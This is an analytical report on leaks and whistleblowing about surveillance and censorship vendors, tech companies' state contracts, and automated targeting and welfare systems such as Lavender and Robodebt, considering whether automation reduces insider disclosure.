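The Hacking Team breach also put the company's spyware within reach of criminals. *Hacking Team claims terrorists can now use its tools*, a 2015 post by the blogger Dissent, quotes the company's warning that "terrorists, extortionists and others" could now deploy it. The risk was real, though Hacking Team had an interest in making the breach sound dangerous. Someone who wanted only to expose the clients could have held back the source code, as Ellsberg held back the volumes of the Pentagon Papers on diplomacy.

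### i-Soon

The i-Soon files, which appeared on GitHub in February 2024, were about a two-thousandth the size of the Hacking Team data. The computer crime site KrebsOnSecurity reported that they consisted of more than 500 documents, including candid staff chats. i-Soon was best known in China for its cybersecurity training courses. Its website had listed the Ministry of Public Security, 11 provincial security bureaus and some 40 municipal police departments as clients, according to an Associated Press report in the Marshall Independent (2024).

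The documents describe how the police buy hacking services. i-Soon collected data from foreign networks and offered it to the police in searchable databases. According to CyberScoop, the material appears to document intrusions into at least 14 governments, as well as universities and pro-democracy organisations in Hong Kong. Analysts at the security company SentinelLabs concluded that government demand drives a competitive market of independent contractors.

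i-Soon also sold tools for monitoring social media abroad. Chinese authorities can order domestic platforms to delete a post, but they can't do that on Facebook or X. As PBS's *Leaked hacking files show Chinese spying on citizens and foreigners alike* explains, they therefore want to find the users who post there from inside China. John Hultquist, chief analyst at the security company Mandiant, told NPR that the leak was "narrow, but it is deep", in a report carried by Michigan Public (2024).

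If the post is taken at face value, the person who posted i-Soon's files seems to have been less concerned about its surveillance work for the police than about how the company was run. Daily Security Review's *iSoon Leaks Internal Documents, GitHub Data Leak Reveals Sensitive Documents* reports that the post began with claims that i-Soon had deceived state agencies, then turned to employees' complaints and the company's money troubles. The Day's *Leaked files from Chinese firm show vast international hacking effort* (2024) adds that the leaker posed as a whistleblower against poor working conditions and "low quality" products.

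The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that Chinese police began an investigation and that two employees confirmed both the leak and the investigation to the Associated Press. The company's website went offline within days.

### Geedge Networks

Geedge Networks sells governments equipment to build their own versions of the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* traces the company to MESA, a laboratory at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. By 2016, MESA's contracts were worth more than 35 million a year, presumably in yuan. Geedge started in 2018, with many MESA engineers on its staff and Fang Binxing, known as the father of the Great Firewall, as chief scientist.

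Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, is a device that telecom operators install to scan, filter or block almost all of a country's internet traffic. Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* describes additional software that lets security agencies look up people who use virtual private networks, which help users get round censorship, and write new blocking rules based on the results. Geedge has tested or installed its products in Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, and in Chinese regions including Xinjiang. In Myanmar it helped the military government block 55 apps, including Signal and WhatsApp, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025).

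On 11 September 2025, Enlace Hacktivista, a site for hacked and leaked material, published about 600 gigabytes of files from Geedge and MESA. A single archive of software packages makes up four fifths of the total. The rest includes source code, internal documents and the tickets that staff used to track faults.

S2W's *Geedge Networks Leak* (2025) infers from file dates that someone took the data in late November 2024. According to Anonymous Network Community's *The Internet Coup* (2025), InterSecLab, a digital security laboratory, learned of the leak around December and spent most of the following year checking and analysing the files with several partners.

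The source code took even longer to analyse. In August 2026, *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (Ablove, Walker and colleagues, 2026) described building and running a working copy of the firewall. The paper also reports peculiarities, such as how the firewall generates random numbers, that let outsiders recognise the product on a network. When someone in China looks up the address of a banned site, the Great Firewall sends back a false answer. Researchers knew of three systems that do this, and the Geedge code matched one of them, according to Risky Bulletin's *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*. The code was also poorly written, and its bugs may help people who develop tools to get round censorship.

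The files also contain much longer lists of websites than researchers had before. *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) extracted 6.9 million domains from the files and found nearly 299,000 censored domains that were missing from the standard lists for testing censorship.

Geedge was also working on software to predict dissent. OODA Loop's *China Explores AI To Predict Potential Dissenters, Leaked Documents Show* summarises Vanderbilt University research on AI tools that would combine location and telecommunications data to identify people who might pose a political risk. The research itself, the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026), calls the leak actual evidence of how China "may be putting such plans into practice". The word "may" is sensible because a developer's files can show what it was building without showing that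 any police force has acted on the results.

### Intellexa and KnownSec

Intellexa sells Predator, spyware that can read encrypted messages on a phone, copy its photos and passwords, and switch on its microphone. In December 2025 two news outlets, Inside Story and Haaretz, and the WAV Research Collective published an investigation based on the company's internal documents, sales material and training videos. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) analyses a selection of this material, which Amnesty's specialists helped to authenticate. It describes the files as leaked but does not identify the source.

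According to the files, the target usually has to open a malicious link before Predator can infect the phone. This is risky for the attacker because a suspicious target may pass the link to investigators. Intellexa therefore developed Aladdin, which infects phones through advertisements. The customer asks a domestic mobile operator for the target's internet address and pays for an advertisement that appears only at that address. Viewing the advertisement is enough to infect the phone, but someone at the mobile operator may still learn whose address the authorities wanted.

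The most striking item is a recording of a mid-2023 training session for support staff. The instructor connected to a customer's system with TeamViewer, an ordinary remote-access program, and confirmed to a colleague that it was a live "customer environment". TeamViewer listed at least ten apparent customers under code names such as Eagle and Falcon. The instructor spent half an hour going through logs, which included details of a failed attempt to infect a phone in Kazakhstan. The same computer could reach the login page for what Amnesty International identifies as the dashboard where customers choose targets and read the stolen data.

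The video doesn't show anyone logging in to the dashboard, and Amnesty International cautions that Intellexa may not have had such access to every customer or at all times. A lawyer for Tal Dilian, the company's founder, responded to the findings by saying that Dilian had committed no crime and operated no cyber system anywhere. But if the analysis is right, Intellexa's support staff could have watched several governments' operations, including those of governments that employed very few people to run the spyware.

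Polish investigators have made a similar allegation about Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. In *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government*, Smalley (2026) reports that the investigators found NSO had exclusive control of the server that infected phones. The Polish agency that used Pegasus did not have the passwords for many administrator accounts. NSO has long denied having access to its customers' operations. In *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*, Starks (2026) reports that prosecutors had charged nine people by December 2026. None of this required a leak, because a new government had ordered an investigation into its predecessor's actions.

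The Intellexa files also helped connect the company with known victims. An internal document from 2020, which advised staff on how to avoid detection, listed file names and settings inside Predator that matched spyware Citizen Lab had found while investigating attacks on people with links to Egypt. Investigators needed both sources because the document did not name any victims and the infected phones did not show who made the spyware.

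KnownSec, a Beijing security company, lost more than 12,000 documents at about the same time, but outsiders have learned less from them. An unknown person uploaded the files to GitHub in early November 2025, and they disappeared before many people had copied them, so DomainTools' *The Knownsec Leak* (2026) had to rely on images of 65 documents. Even these showed clients among the police and military research institutes, and a database of 24,241 organisations in 26 regions, sorted by sectors such as energy and defence. According to Risky Bulletin's *Another Chinese security firm has its data leaked*, the newest files dated from 2023.

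The Hacking Team data was harder to suppress. Engadget reports that someone tried to knock offline the sites that were sharing it, and that this only led more people to share it.

### The examples that train a censor

In early 2025 a security researcher known as NetAskari found an unsecured database on a server belonging to the Chinese technology company Baidu. It contained material for training a language model to detect politically sensitive posts. NetAskari shared a sample with the technology news site TechCrunch, which reported that the latest entries dated from December 2024. Nobody has established who built the dataset. Many organisations rent Baidu's servers, so its location doesn't show that Baidu built it.

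AiNews' *Leaked Dataset Reveals China Is Using AI to Scale Online Censorship* reports more than 133,000 labelled examples. The topics included pollution, labour disputes, rural poverty, Taiwan, military activity and satire about current leaders. According to TechNadu's *Advanced Chinese AI Censorship System Exposed by Dataset Leaked Online*, Michael Caster of the rights organisation Article 19 pointed to the phrase "public opinion work" in the data, which people commonly associate with China's internet regulator. The phrase links the dataset to official censorship, though not to any particular office. The Chinese embassy in Washington told TechCrunch that it opposed "groundless attacks and slanders against China".

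Older censorship systems relied on lists of banned keywords and people who reviewed the posts the lists flagged. Xiao Qiang, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) that a language model trained on censorship instructions would be much more efficient and make finer distinctions. It would presumably also need fewer reviewers.

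Human reviewers can learn much of the job from colleagues and remember it, but a model's developers have to write the same judgements down as instructions and examples, which anyone with access to the file can copy. A former reviewer might recall only that posts about rural poverty were sensitive, while the dataset shows which posts its makers had in mind. To learn how the finished model performed or what happened to the people who wrote such posts, an outsider would still need the system's logs or someone who had worked with it.

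NetAskari has since found another open system, an unsecured web dashboard for tracking foreigners in China, with a tab for looking up files on journalists (Zheng, 2026, *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide*). Outsiders made both discoveries by looking for databases that their owners had left open, so neither needed an insider.

### Why vendors are weak points

Some technology workers object openly to what their employers build, but a vendor's employee may also have purely commercial reasons to leak. Many of i-Soon's hackers reportedly earned less than $1,000 a month, low pay even in China. They had the knowledge of intelligence officers but apparently not the status or pension that might have kept them loyal. A state that replaces its own officers with a contractor's product may be giving its secrets to people with less reason to keep them.

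Some people at vendors also leak for reasons of conscience. For an investigation into American technology companies' role in Chinese policing, AP obtained thousands of pages of classified documents, blueprints and accounts from a Chinese military contractor. A whistleblower had taken them out of the country and passed them on through an intermediary. Both refused to be named for fear of retribution, so they evidently did not think working for a contractor would protect them.

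According to Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, InterSecLab found that a government can now buy a ready-made national firewall from Geedge instead of spending years developing one. The buyer needs fewer engineers of its own, so fewer of its citizens know how the firewall works. But it shares a supplier with other governments, and a leak at that supplier exposes all of them. Features that Geedge built for Xinjiang were to become available to all its clients, according to another Lantern summary, so people in Myanmar can learn about their own firewall from files about Xinjiang.

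Careful vendors try to isolate customers from one another. Intellexa's 2020 document says that each customer should have its own encryption keys, so that a breach at one doesn't expose the others. But in 2023, Intellexa's support staff could apparently reach at least ten customers from a single program.

To sell a system, a company has to explain what it does. A police force has less need to describe its own methods so plainly. Intellexa's brochure listed everything that Predator could take from a phone. Another leak, 399 pages from the Beijing AI company GoLaxy, lists a Chinese military psychological warfare unit among the company's clients, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). Vendors can be discreet, though. The Globe and Mail found that even Geedge's induction papers for new staff referred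 only to projects in "East Africa" and "South Asia". Salespeople also exaggerate, so a brochure is weaker evidence that a product works than a log or a support ticket.

Several security companies protected their own files poorly. Hacking Team had weak passwords, and Intellexa used live customer data in a training video. Small firms that compete on price may spend little on protecting themselves, and their customers can't easily check how secure they are.

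### Intruders mistaken for insiders

These cases are better evidence that automated systems remain open to exposure than that insiders will expose them. An outsider broke into Hacking Team, and the censorship dataset was left open. The sources of the i-Soon, Geedge, KnownSec and Intellexa files are unknown. The military contractor case reported by AP is the only one with a confirmed whistleblower.

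Several analysts believe an i-Soon employee leaked the company's files. KrebsOnSecurity's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) gives some of their reasons. The staff were unhappy, the email account behind the GitHub profile was created a month before the leak, and the files appeared on the first working day after the Chinese New Year. The dates suggest planning, but an outsider could also have planned the leak. Infosecurity Magazine's *I-Soon GitHub Leak* reports that an analyst compared six possible sources, including a rival contractor, a foreign intelligence agency and a criminal, and judged a vengeful former employee the most likely.

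A rival that leaked the files would have had good reason to present them as an employee's protest. Tsui notes that i-Soon had recently been in a lawsuit with a competitor, Chengdu 404. The chosen documents made i-Soon look incompetent and dishonest to its government clients, which would have suited a competitor just as much as an angry employee.

If most vendor disclosures come from employees, they will probably become rarer as AI takes over programming and customer support. Staff cuts will make little difference if most disclosures come from intruders, since the number will then depend on how well companies protect their files. Counting every vendor leak as an insider's decision would overstate the per-person leak rate.

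### What happened after exposure

Exposure seldom ended the surveillance. As of June 2026, SpyLedger (2026), a database of surveillance companies, had found no American or European Union sanctions against Geedge. Sanctions on one vendor may also create business for another. When the Canadian company Sandvine left Pakistan under US sanctions, Geedge took over the national firewall and reportedly reused Sandvine's equipment, according to Lantern.

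Intellexa had faced several years of public exposure, a Greek fine and US sanctions before its files came out. Even so, Amnesty International found an attempted Predator attack on a human rights lawyer in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. *Intellexa's Global Corporate Web* (Vögele, 2025) reported continuing activity in several countries, including Iraq. Intellexa had changed its servers and techniques, so exposure had probably hindered it somewhat. In December 2025 four people, three of them linked to the company, were on trial in Greece over the use of Predator there. Amnesty International's *Angola* (2026) then reported that Predator had infected a prominent journalist's phone, and the company again did not reply to questions.

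Governments that no longer trust vendors can build systems themselves. Amnesty International believes some have already developed their own ways of infecting phones through advertisements. Building in-house would remove sales brochures and foreign support staff as sources of leaks, but the government would have to hire its own engineers, who could also leak.

Files also leak from state organisations. The CIA's hacking tools leaked even though the agency wrote them itself. In the Geedge leak, the documents and code from MESA, the state laboratory, take up more than five times as much space as the company's own documents and tickets.

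## Technology workers who exposed their own companies' projects

Most versions of the argument about automation concern clerks, officers and soldiers. Engineers, managers and policy staff at technology companies get less attention, although a state that automates depends on them more. Some of them have exposed what their employers were building. One disclosure helped to end a project and another led a company to withdraw services, but several informed the public and changed little else.

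### A censored search engine

In August 2018, The Intercept's *Google Plans to Launch Censored Search Engine in China, Leaked Documents Reveal* reported that Google was building a search app for China, code-named Dragonfly, that would block websites and search terms about human rights, democracy, religion and peaceful protest. Work had begun in spring 2017 and sped up after chief executive Sundar Pichai met a top Chinese official that December. The Intercept relied on internal documents and unnamed people familiar with the plans.

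The leak informed Google's employees about Dragonfly, a project that relatively few of them had known of, according to The Next Web's *Google allegedly working on censored search engine for Chinese market* (2018). Two days later, the reporter Ryan Gallagher wrote about an uproar among Google's staff, and the day after that about pressure from lawmakers (Gallagher (2018), *Google China Censored Search Coverage*). More internal material followed. In October, *Leaked Transcript of Private Meeting Contradicts Google’s Official Story on China* (Gallagher, 2018) reported that human rights groups, senators and Vice President Mike Pence had criticised Dragonfly. A Google executive told a Senate committee in July 2019 that the company had terminated the project.

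Nobody can say how much of this was due to the employees and how much to the politicians, but neither group could have objected to a project it didn't know about. The timing also helped, because Google had not yet launched the app and could still stop the project.

When one company drops a project, another may take it over. In 2018, thousands of Google engineers objected to Project Maven, which used machine learning to help the US military with intelligence and drone strikes. Some of them had learned of Google's involvement from the news, according to In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*. Google declined to renew the contract, and the data-analysis company Palantir took it over, Fortune (2026) reports.

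### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's counterpart to the NSA, was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The reporters had interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian had obtained internal Microsoft documents. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* says that the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, while Azure could hold those of millions of people. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to some 200 million hours of audio. The documents do not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

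Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it looked for an excuse in the recordings.

A dedicated team of Microsoft engineers, some of them former members of the unit, had worked with it. One intelligence source said the unit was not supposed to tell Microsoft exactly what the data was, but "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out", given that the company knew the files were audio and that the unit had run out of space. Microsoft said it had not known of any surveillance of civilians.

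The company then opened a review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that it had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting and had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's storage and AI services. Smith (2025) writes in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company does not open customers' files in such investigations, so it had examined only its own business records and messages. He thanked the Guardian, which had relied partly on sources outside Microsoft with information the company could not access.

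The case depended on insiders at both Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Microsoft's documents showed how much the military was storing, and the people in Israeli intelligence explained what the recordings were for. If the army had automated its analysts' work, Microsoft's employees could still have leaked how much was stored, but probably not what it was used for.

Microsoft did not end its wider business with the Israeli military. The unit had reportedly already moved the recordings to other providers, according to The Daily Star's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military’s use of spy tech for Gaza, West Bank*, so the surveillance may have continued with little interruption. In October Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups published a letter asking Microsoft to suspend any business that contributed to serious abuses. Microsoft changed its procedures in June 2026, announcing stricter human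 rights checks on security customers and new channels for employees to report concerns internally, according to Adelson (2026) in *After the storm over the IDF and 8200*, a Hebrew article on the news site ynet. Such channels could reveal problems earlier, but they also let the company decide whether anyone outside learns of them.

### Palantir and Facebook

Palantir's software combines data from many sources, and its customers include armies, police forces and the immigration agency ICE. In April 2025, 404 Media's *Leaked* published internal chat messages and pages from a company wiki, which showed that Palantir was helping ICE locate people marked for deportation. Managers had also written answers that employees could send to friends or relatives who asked about the work.

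404 Media's *This Is Palantir’s Justification for Building ICE’s Master Database* acknowledges that ICE published a procurement document with similar details that same day, so the public would have learned of the contract without the leak. The leak also revealed how the company described the project to its own staff.

The following month, 13 former employees published a letter condemning Palantir's work with the Trump administration. NPR's *Former Palantir workers condemn company's work with Trump administration* (2025) reports that they included software engineers, managers and a member of the privacy and civil liberties team. The company had about 4,000 employees. ICE was paying Palantir $30 million at the time and renewed the contract in September, bringing the total to about $60 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

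Employees questioned the work again in January 2026, this time in a company-wide chat channel. Wired obtained the messages, and Futurism summarised them. Dozens of colleagues endorsed some of the critical posts. One employee had read about asylum seekers with no criminal record being rounded up and wrote, "Surely we aren't helping do that?" A vendor's staff can know their software well and still have to learn from the news how a customer uses it.

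The software may also show a customer's staff information they would not otherwise have seen. Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, reports that ICE let new recruits use ELITE, an app for finding immigrants, before they had passed background checks. In that case, automation gave more people access to restricted information, at least for a while.

Palantir is not known to have lost a contract because of any of these disclosures. They may still be useful to Congress, because Democrats take control in January 2027 and are preparing to investigate the company's government work. Palantir has hired a former Democratic senator, Jon Tester, as an adviser (Yildirim (2026), *Palantir Hires Former Democratic Senator and Braces for Political Backlash*).

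The Facebook disclosure came years after the events it described. Sarah Wynn-Williams was the company's director of global public policy until 2017. In 2025 she published a memoir, *Careless People*, and on 9 April she told a Senate subcommittee that Facebook had worked with the Chinese Communist Party to build and test censorship tools. Radio Free Asia's *Facebook’s Zuckerberg oversaw censorship tool for China* (2025) reports her claim that one tool had operated in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Meta, Facebook's parent company, told The Daily Signal that her testimony was "divorced from reality" and that Mark Zuckerberg had been open about his interest in offering services in China.

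She gave her account eight years after leaving, when it could add to the public record but could hardly stop the project. It does show that former employees can remain potential sources for years.

### A censor at Weibo

Unlike the American companies' employees, Liu Lipeng could not take his story to journalists at home who were free to publish it. In 2011, straight out of college, he joined the Chinese microblogging platform Sina Weibo as a content reviewer. A company bus took him to an industrial park outside Tianjin each morning (Yi-Ling Liu, 2026, *A Day in the Life of an Internet Censor*). He earned 2,000 yuan a month for day shifts of 11 hours and night shifts of 13, according to Made in China Journal's *Me and My Censor* (2025). He later told Radio Free Asia that he had expected to look for pornography and hate speech, and hadn't realised he would be part of "such a huge machine" (*Former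 Chinese Censor Calls on Social Media Users to Stand Up*).

Liu hardly deleted anything for four months in 2013. He let three or four thousand posts build up and then released them all with one click, as Melbourne Asia Review's *Me and My Censor* recounts. This was refusal rather than leaking, and he could not have done it if software had made the decisions.

In late 2015 a former employee of Weibo's censorship department, who asked to remain anonymous, contacted the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press freedom group in New York. This person supplied several hundred pages of censorship logs, which CPJ used in *The business of censorship* (2016). The source said the logs contained most of the department's internal orders from April 2011 to late 2014, according to China Digital Times' *Documents Show How Weibo Filters Sensitive News*. The logs included daily briefings on forbidden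 topics and instructions for handling particular posts, and they show Weibo trying to satisfy government censors without driving away its users. CPJ published an interview with the former employee in *Read and delete* (2016) but could not verify the person's account.

The logs gave outsiders several years of evidence about how Weibo worked, but did not end censorship there. An organisation abroad made them public. The other cases come from American companies, so they are little help in judging how often an engineer in Beijing would take such a risk, or whether anyone in China could publish the material.

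Someone in Liu's old job today may see only the posts that are difficult for the software. A platform with fewer reviewers to instruct might also produce fewer briefings that employees could take with them when they leave.

### Dismissals, lawsuits and promises of silence

Companies have punished employees for open protest as well as for disclosure. Hossam Nasr, a Microsoft engineer who worked on Azure, says he did not know at first that his work was supporting Israeli military operations. He helped start a protest group, No Azure for Apartheid, and in October 2024 organised a vigil on the company's campus for Palestinians killed in Gaza. Microsoft fired him the next day, according to In These Times. Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud* reports that Microsoft fired five employees in connection with protests. The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts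 Israeli access to products over Gaza surveillance* (2025) puts the number fired or arrested at a dozen.

Meta sued Wynn-Williams and obtained a gag order, according to *Hawley Hosts Facebook Whistleblower, Exposes Company's Stunning Complicity with China* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office. Hawley, who chaired her hearing, also said Meta had forced courts to order her book off the shelves. That is hard to reconcile with an AP report in Newsday (2025) that the book had sold 60,000 copies.

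Many companies prefer to prevent criticism by contract. Palantir asks most departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, NPR reports, and many of them also hold company stock. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

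These agreements affect the people who would otherwise have the least to lose by speaking out. Former employees cannot be dismissed, and in these cases nearly everyone who criticised a company under their own name and described its work from the inside had already left. The people who leaked internal documents from Microsoft and Palantir stayed anonymous. In the volunteer's dilemma, a large sum that depends on silence raises the cost of reporting, and can do so for years after the job ends.

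### Whether engineers are becoming fewer

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, and some technology companies are cutting staff. Microsoft announced in July 2026 that it would lay off about 2.1% of its employees (Israel National News, *About 2.1% of Microsoft's employees to be laid off* (2026)). That November it offered some staff up to nine months' pay to leave voluntarily, but not the roughly 3,000 people at its Israeli research and development centre (NEWSru.co.il, *Microsoft's programme of cuts will not affect Israel* (2026), in Russian). Neither source shows that AI had taken over the jobs.

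Cuts of this size would hardly affect the chance of a leak. Under Grimes's formula, a company with 4,000 insiders, the size of Palantir in 2025, would have a 63% chance of at least one leak in a year. This uses the higher of his two leak rates, 2.5 in 10,000 a year. Cutting 2.1% of the staff would lower the chance to 62%, halving the staff would lower it to 39%, and cutting nine tenths would lower it to 10%. The rate may be wrong for Palantir, but a company would still need to cut very deeply to become safe from leaks through smaller numbers alone.

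Which workers are replaced matters more than how many. Nasr worked on Azure without knowing about its military use, so at that point he was not a potential leaker. A programmer who builds one component may never learn who will use the finished product. If coding agents take over such jobs, the engineer who directs them will probably need to know more about the whole system than any of those programmers did. The pool of potential leakers would then shrink less than the workforce.

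Microsoft's project with Unit 8200 also involved much work besides programming. According to +972 Magazine, executives negotiated the partnership, staff at the Israeli subsidiary worked closely with the unit, and an internal document described daily contact between the two sides. AI could write most of the code for a similar project today, but a company would still want people to negotiate with an important customer, and those negotiators would know who the customer is and often what it wants. Large data centres also need technicians, though they may know nothing about what is stored there.

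Automation may reduce employees' leverage after a leak more than it shrinks the pool of potential leakers. Dragonfly became a crisis for Google partly because thousands of employees who weren't working on it objected, and Google needed them. In mid-2026 a Microsoft technician in Italy resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200 and reminded colleagues that they had power because they built its technology (ynet, *Join the workers' intifada* (2026)). That argument is weaker if AI does much of the building. A company that can replace objectors cheaply has less reason to listen to them, even if just as many documents leak.

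Employees' influence appears to have declined since 2018, though AI is not the only possible cause. The former Palantir employees described resistance among technology workers in Trump's second term as muted. Fortune reports that Palantir, in a manifesto, urged American companies to build AI weapons and not give in to protesters. Some companies have also restricted internal discussion, which makes it harder for employees to discover that colleagues share their doubts. But Palantir's staff may never have objected as much as Google's did, and public criticism does not depend on staff numbers. For example, a month before the Unit 8200 story appeared, sixty Microsoft investors with shares worth $80 million demanded a review of how customers used the company's AI tools.

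### Legal protection in late 2026

The United States has no federal law specifically protecting AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to *S. 1792* on the bill tracker Legisletter, and the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for it in October. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

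The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill, would forbid employers to retaliate against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, it covers current and former employees and independent contractors, all of whom must have acted in good faith but do not have to prove that anyone broke the law.

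California's AI safety law includes whistleblower protections, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). In September 2026, New York's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure website, anonymously if they wished (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

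Most of the disclosures about Google, Microsoft and Palantir would probably fall outside such protections. The employees went to journalists, and *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (Politics and Rights Review, 2026) argues that US law protects people or leaves them exposed depending on whom they tell. The projects were also not clearly illegal. In a 2024 open letter, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower laws cover violations of the law, while the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. An engineer who learns that a lawful contract will help a government watch its critics has the same problem, and would benefit from legal advice before contacting a reporter.

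## Disclosures by people who worked beside automated systems

Besides the people who build and sell an automated system, others approve what it proposes, deal with its mistakes or keep it running. AI could take over many of these jobs next. How much the public would then lose depends on how often such workers have exposed anything. Four systems offer some evidence: an Israeli targeting system, an Australian debt scheme, the British Post Office's accounting software and the phone apps of US immigration officers. The Australian and British systems were ordinary software, but they are relevant because people relied on their output to accuse others.

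### Lavender

Lavender rates people in Gaza by their suspected ties to Palestinian armed groups, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Fortune (2024) reports that it gave almost everyone there a score from one to 100, based on how many characteristics they matched in a dataset that included some civil defence workers. People with high scores became potential targets for assassination.

The public learned of the Israeli army's Lavender system on 3 April 2024, six months into the war. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and helped to generate targets with AI. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people. One of them spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew that about 10% of the system's choices were errors. Another program,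 Where's Daddy?, tracked the targets so that the army could bomb them at home with their families.

At 20 seconds each, one person could approve 37,000 targets in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The army therefore needed very few people for this step, but six insiders still spoke to a journalist within half a year.

The officers did not have to look at the raw intelligence or find out why Lavender had chosen someone. But they knew how little they were checking, and they mainly disclosed that. They could say much less about how the system worked. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) summarises a study of six systems, including Lavender and China's IJOP. The researchers found the least information about how the systems were designed, developed and tested. For Lavender, the IJOP and a Moscow payment system, they also found gaps in what outsiders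 knew about oversight.

The Israeli military disputes the officers' account. It said Lavender's output was not a list of "confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, described such tools as a very preliminary step, after which legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers analysed the recommendations more carefully. Each account could be true of a different period or kind of target, since the six officers were mainly describing the first weeks of the war. Fortune could not verify the officers' claims, and testimony without documents is unlikely to settle the dispute.

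Automation seems to have let the Israeli army attack more targets rather than employ fewer people. Ben Daniel (2026) writes in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that two days into the war, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November 2023, the army said it had attacked 15,000, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. When each reviewer approves more strikes, any reviewer who speaks out can describe more of them.

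An earlier +972 Magazine report, from 2023, revealed a system for choosing buildings to bomb, which a former intelligence officer called "a mass assassination factory", according to The Conversation. Both disclosures came faster than the Pentagon Papers did, but too late for anyone killed in the first weeks of the war, which continued long after both reports.

More officers have spoken since. In September 2026 the documentary *NAZA*, named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, premiered in Venice. Its makers say in *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) that it shows, through the testimony of those responsible, that the killing of civilians was calculated. Refusenik's *Israeli Whistleblowers Expose the Machinery of Algorithmic Slaughter* (2026) reports that 24 intelligence personnel appear in the film and that Netanyahu was demanding criminal indictments. Israel condemned the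 film when almost nobody had seen it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Almost no one has seen NAZA*.

Grobman (2026) makes a more substantial criticism in the opinion article *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, arguing that the film treats a partial view of the targeting chain as the whole. Grobman writes that intelligence and casualty estimates informed commanders' decisions but were not the decisions themselves. This is a fair objection to any single witness in a divided organisation. Journalists can partly overcome it by finding witnesses at different points in the chain, but this becomes harder as software takes over more of those points.

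### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. The system compared the income recipients reported with averaged annual pay data from the tax office, and recipients had to disprove any resulting debt, as The Canberra Times explains.

The averaging was the main flaw, because welfare payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income for the other half. Their annual average is $1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits.

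Staff had previously checked such cases by hand. The government removed staff from the process to raise as many debts in a week as the department usually raised in a year, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. A royal commission later called their removal a key factor in the harm the scheme caused.

Some compliance officers remained and could still see individual cases. One of them, Colleen Taylor in Queensland, began writing to her supervisor and an internal help desk about the averaged data in early 2016, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. She warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people. Nobody acted on her warnings, and she retired in mid-2017.

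Senior officials knew of the problem before the scheme began. In January 2015 Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, emailed her concerns about averaging. That month another official drafted an email warning that existing policy and legislation did not support the proposal, but someone later toned the wording down. In March 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson and another official, Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). Withnell had intentionally misled officers of Wilson's department in 2015. The commission cleared four other people.

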